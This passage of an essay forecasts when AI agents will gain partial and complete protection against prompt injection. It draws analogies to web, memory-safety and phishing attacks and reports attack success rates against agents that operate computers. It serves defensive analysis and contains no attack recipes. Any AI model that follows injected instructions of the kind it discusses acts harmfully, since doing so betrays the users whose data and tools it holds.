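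The rule leaves out all the available evidence about prompt injection, including the failed defenses, the falling attack success rates and the web attacks themselves. It also gives the same odds for platform support as for wide protection, because both have been missing for the same 4.2 years. Those odds can be right for both milestones only if the two arrive together.

The web attacks provide a rough check on the rule. When XSS and CSRF were each 4.2 years old, the rule would have given each about a 25% chance of waiting as long for platform support as it did, based on the lower figures in the table of intervals. The higher figures give 16% for XSS and 19% for CSRF. Clickjacking already had its defense by that age. Two cases are too few to refute the rule, but they suggest that it is more likely to underestimate the wait for web-like problems than to overestimate it.

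### How the starting date changes the answer

For prompt injection itself, the choice of starting date makes little difference unless the problem is defined much more broadly:

| Starting point | Age in years | Even chance of a defense by | Three in four chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, May 2022 | 4.6 | Mid-2031 | 2040 |
| Public naming, September 2022 | 4.2 | Early 2031 | Mid-2039 |
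| Paper on indirect injection, February 2023 | 3.8 | Late 2030 | 2038 |
| Attacks on image classifiers, 2013 | 13 | Late 2039 | 2065 |

The last row applies if prompt injection is a new form of an older weakness in machine learning. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and the field had no complete defense ten years later. Defining the problem this way makes the even-chance date almost nine years later.

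The starting dates of the web attacks matter more for the rank method. Clickjacking took eight years to reach platform support, counting from its first report in 2002. Prompt injection, at 4.6 years, hasn't lasted that long, so the minimum chance that it outlasts all three falls from one in three back to one in four.

The XSS timeline could also start earlier. CERT's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000), which made the name public, said that discussion sites had "long guarded" against scripts in users' messages, and that most refused or encoded such input. Sites were therefore using the fix for that form of the attack before XSS had a name. An earlier start would lengthen the wait for browser support, but it would also make the original fix look less impressive, because developers had used it for years without applying it to the rest of the site.

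### Memory errors, spam and phishing

Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and XSS, and conclude from these older attacks that "detection lost and structure won." That is a good guide to which defenses to build, but little help in estimating how long they will take. Their table lists a fix for each older attack, and developers are still applying some of those fixes.

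A buffer overflow is a memory-safety bug in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it, which can let an attacker take control. The Morris worm spread this way in 1988. In 2004, Microsoft added a general defense to Windows that used a processor feature to stop ordinary data from running as code. Attackers then learned to get around this by reusing pieces of a program's own code. Some programming languages already prevented most memory-safety bugs before the worm, but companies are still moving old programs to such languages 38 years after it.

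Spam and phishing also resemble prompt injection because the attack is ordinary language that a filter has to judge. In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. It wasn't, but email providers eventually filtered it well enough that most people could tolerate the rest. Second Thoughts quotes a Google security manager, Wen, who hopes for a similar outcome with prompt injection, in which "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much."

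Phishing has been common since the 1990s and has caused far more harm to the people it deceives. One partial defense, DMARC, published in 2012, lets the owner of a domain tell email providers what to do with messages forged in its name. In June 2026 Helme found DMARC records on 398,597 sites, but about half of those records were set only to monitor. The 193,398 sites with records telling providers to quarantine or reject forged messages were 24% of all the sites that responded. Some of the others may never send email, but messages forged in their name can still deceive people. DMARC also doesn't stop scammers who send email from domains they registered themselves.

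With memory errors, spam and phishing added to the three web attacks, four of the six cases have gone more than 25 years without wide and reliable protection. If prompt injection is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of these cases by duration, it has at least a four in seven chance of also taking more than 26.8 years, which would put wide protection after mid-2049. With only the web attacks, that chance is at least one in four. SQL injection, which is now rare, would make the estimate earlier. Honest choices about which cases to include can therefore move the middle of the forecast by ten years or more.

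### Which attacks become famous

All three web attacks got a defense that works where developers use it properly. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord connects with Gott's rule, can be used to estimate roughly how likely the next case is to fail. After *n* successes and no failures, that chance is 1/(*n* + 2). With three successes, prompt injection has a one in five chance of never getting such a defense.

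The estimate assumes that the choice of the three attacks didn't depend on how they turned out. But they make a useful comparison partly because their defenses have well-documented histories. If an attack never got a workable defense, companies might have abandoned the vulnerable feature, and people would remember a dead product instead of an unsolved security problem. This suggests the chance of failure is higher than one in five.

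Selection can also make the waits look too long, because browser makers fix many flaws within weeks, and those flaws rarely get a lasting name. This matters less for prompt injection, which has already gone unsolved for 4.2 years. A better class would include every new kind of attack reported in some period, say 2000 to 2010, whatever happened to it afterward, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

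### From the web's pace to the pace of agents

The differences between websites and agents don't all point the same way, and most affect only part of the wait:

| Difference from the web | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|
| AI companies can update a model for all customers at once | Shorter, once a defense exists |
| Few businesses depend on old agents, and AI can rewrite much of the code | Shorter, once a defense exists |
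| Training has quickly reduced attack success rates | Shorter for partial protection |
| No known way to separate instructions from data inside a model | Longer for complete protection |
| Strict limits stop agents from doing useful work | Longer, especially for general assistants |
| Thousands of companies build agents, and some people run their own models | Longer for the last users |
| No large, well-documented loss so far | Longer until there is one |

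Because of these differences, a single date for both partial and complete protection would be misleading. Partial protection means that an agent's default settings prevent most serious harm in common tasks, even when attackers adapt, though some attacks still succeed. Complete protection means that nobody knows a reliable way to inject a general assistant that can read untrusted material and use private data and powerful tools while keeping most of its usefulness.

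The estimate for partial protection starts in spring 2025, with containment designs such as CaMeL. Clickjacking took two years to go from a described fix to platform support, and the same interval would put partial protection at spring 2027. That is probably close to the earliest realistic date, because the leading companies have so far shipped different parts of the defense. Allowing four more years for the harder products gives a range of 2027 to 2031.

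CSRF is a better guide to how protection spreads once good defaults exist. After the major web frameworks had good defaults, wide protection took another seven to nine years. If the leading agents have good defaults by 2028, the same pace would bring wide protection in 2035 to 2037. Central updates and newer code should make this faster. If they halve the wait, which is only a guess, most users would have partial protection by about 2032. A range of 2030 to 2036 allows for some error in either direction.

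Coding agents, which have resisted attacks better, will probably be near the early end of that range, and agents that click through websites near the late end. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all safeguards on had a 50% success rate with unlimited attempts when the model operated a computer, and zero in coding environments.

Complete protection first requires a discovery, and web history is no guide to how long that takes because the fixes for web attacks were so easy to find. Gott's rule seems appropriate only for this part of the problem, because nobody can identify a natural time scale for inventing a new kind of model or a much better way to train one. Adoption does have time scales, which the web attacks illustrate. The middle half of Gott's distribution runs from 1.4 to 12.6 more years, which puts the discovery between 2028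 and 2039.

If every leading product adopts the discovery within two to four years, they will all have it sometime between 2030 and 2043. If most users then get it within another two to seven years, that moves the range to between 2032 and 2050. The seven-year figure comes from the faster end of the CSRF estimate, and the two-year figure applies if the defense reaches users mostly through central updates.

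| Illustrative range | Partial protection | Complete protection, if it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every leading product offers it | 2027 to 2031 | 2030 to 2043 |
| Most users have it | 2030 to 2036 | 2032 to 2050 |

These ranges illustrate the method and aren't measurements. Each should have very roughly an even chance of containing the true date, with most of the remaining probability on later dates. The dates for complete protection also depend on a fix being possible. If there is a one in four chance that no fix is possible, which is slightly higher than the chance Laplace's rule gives, the chance that most users get complete protection between 2032 and 2050 falls from about 50% to a little under 40%.

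In 2025, the Manifold market gave an 83% chance that at least one robust system would exist by January 2030. That is much higher than the chance of about 42% that Gott's rule gives for the discovery itself happening by then. To get close to 83%, a forecaster has to believe that attack success rates will keep falling as they have recently, and that the trained models will hold up against people who study them for weaknesses.
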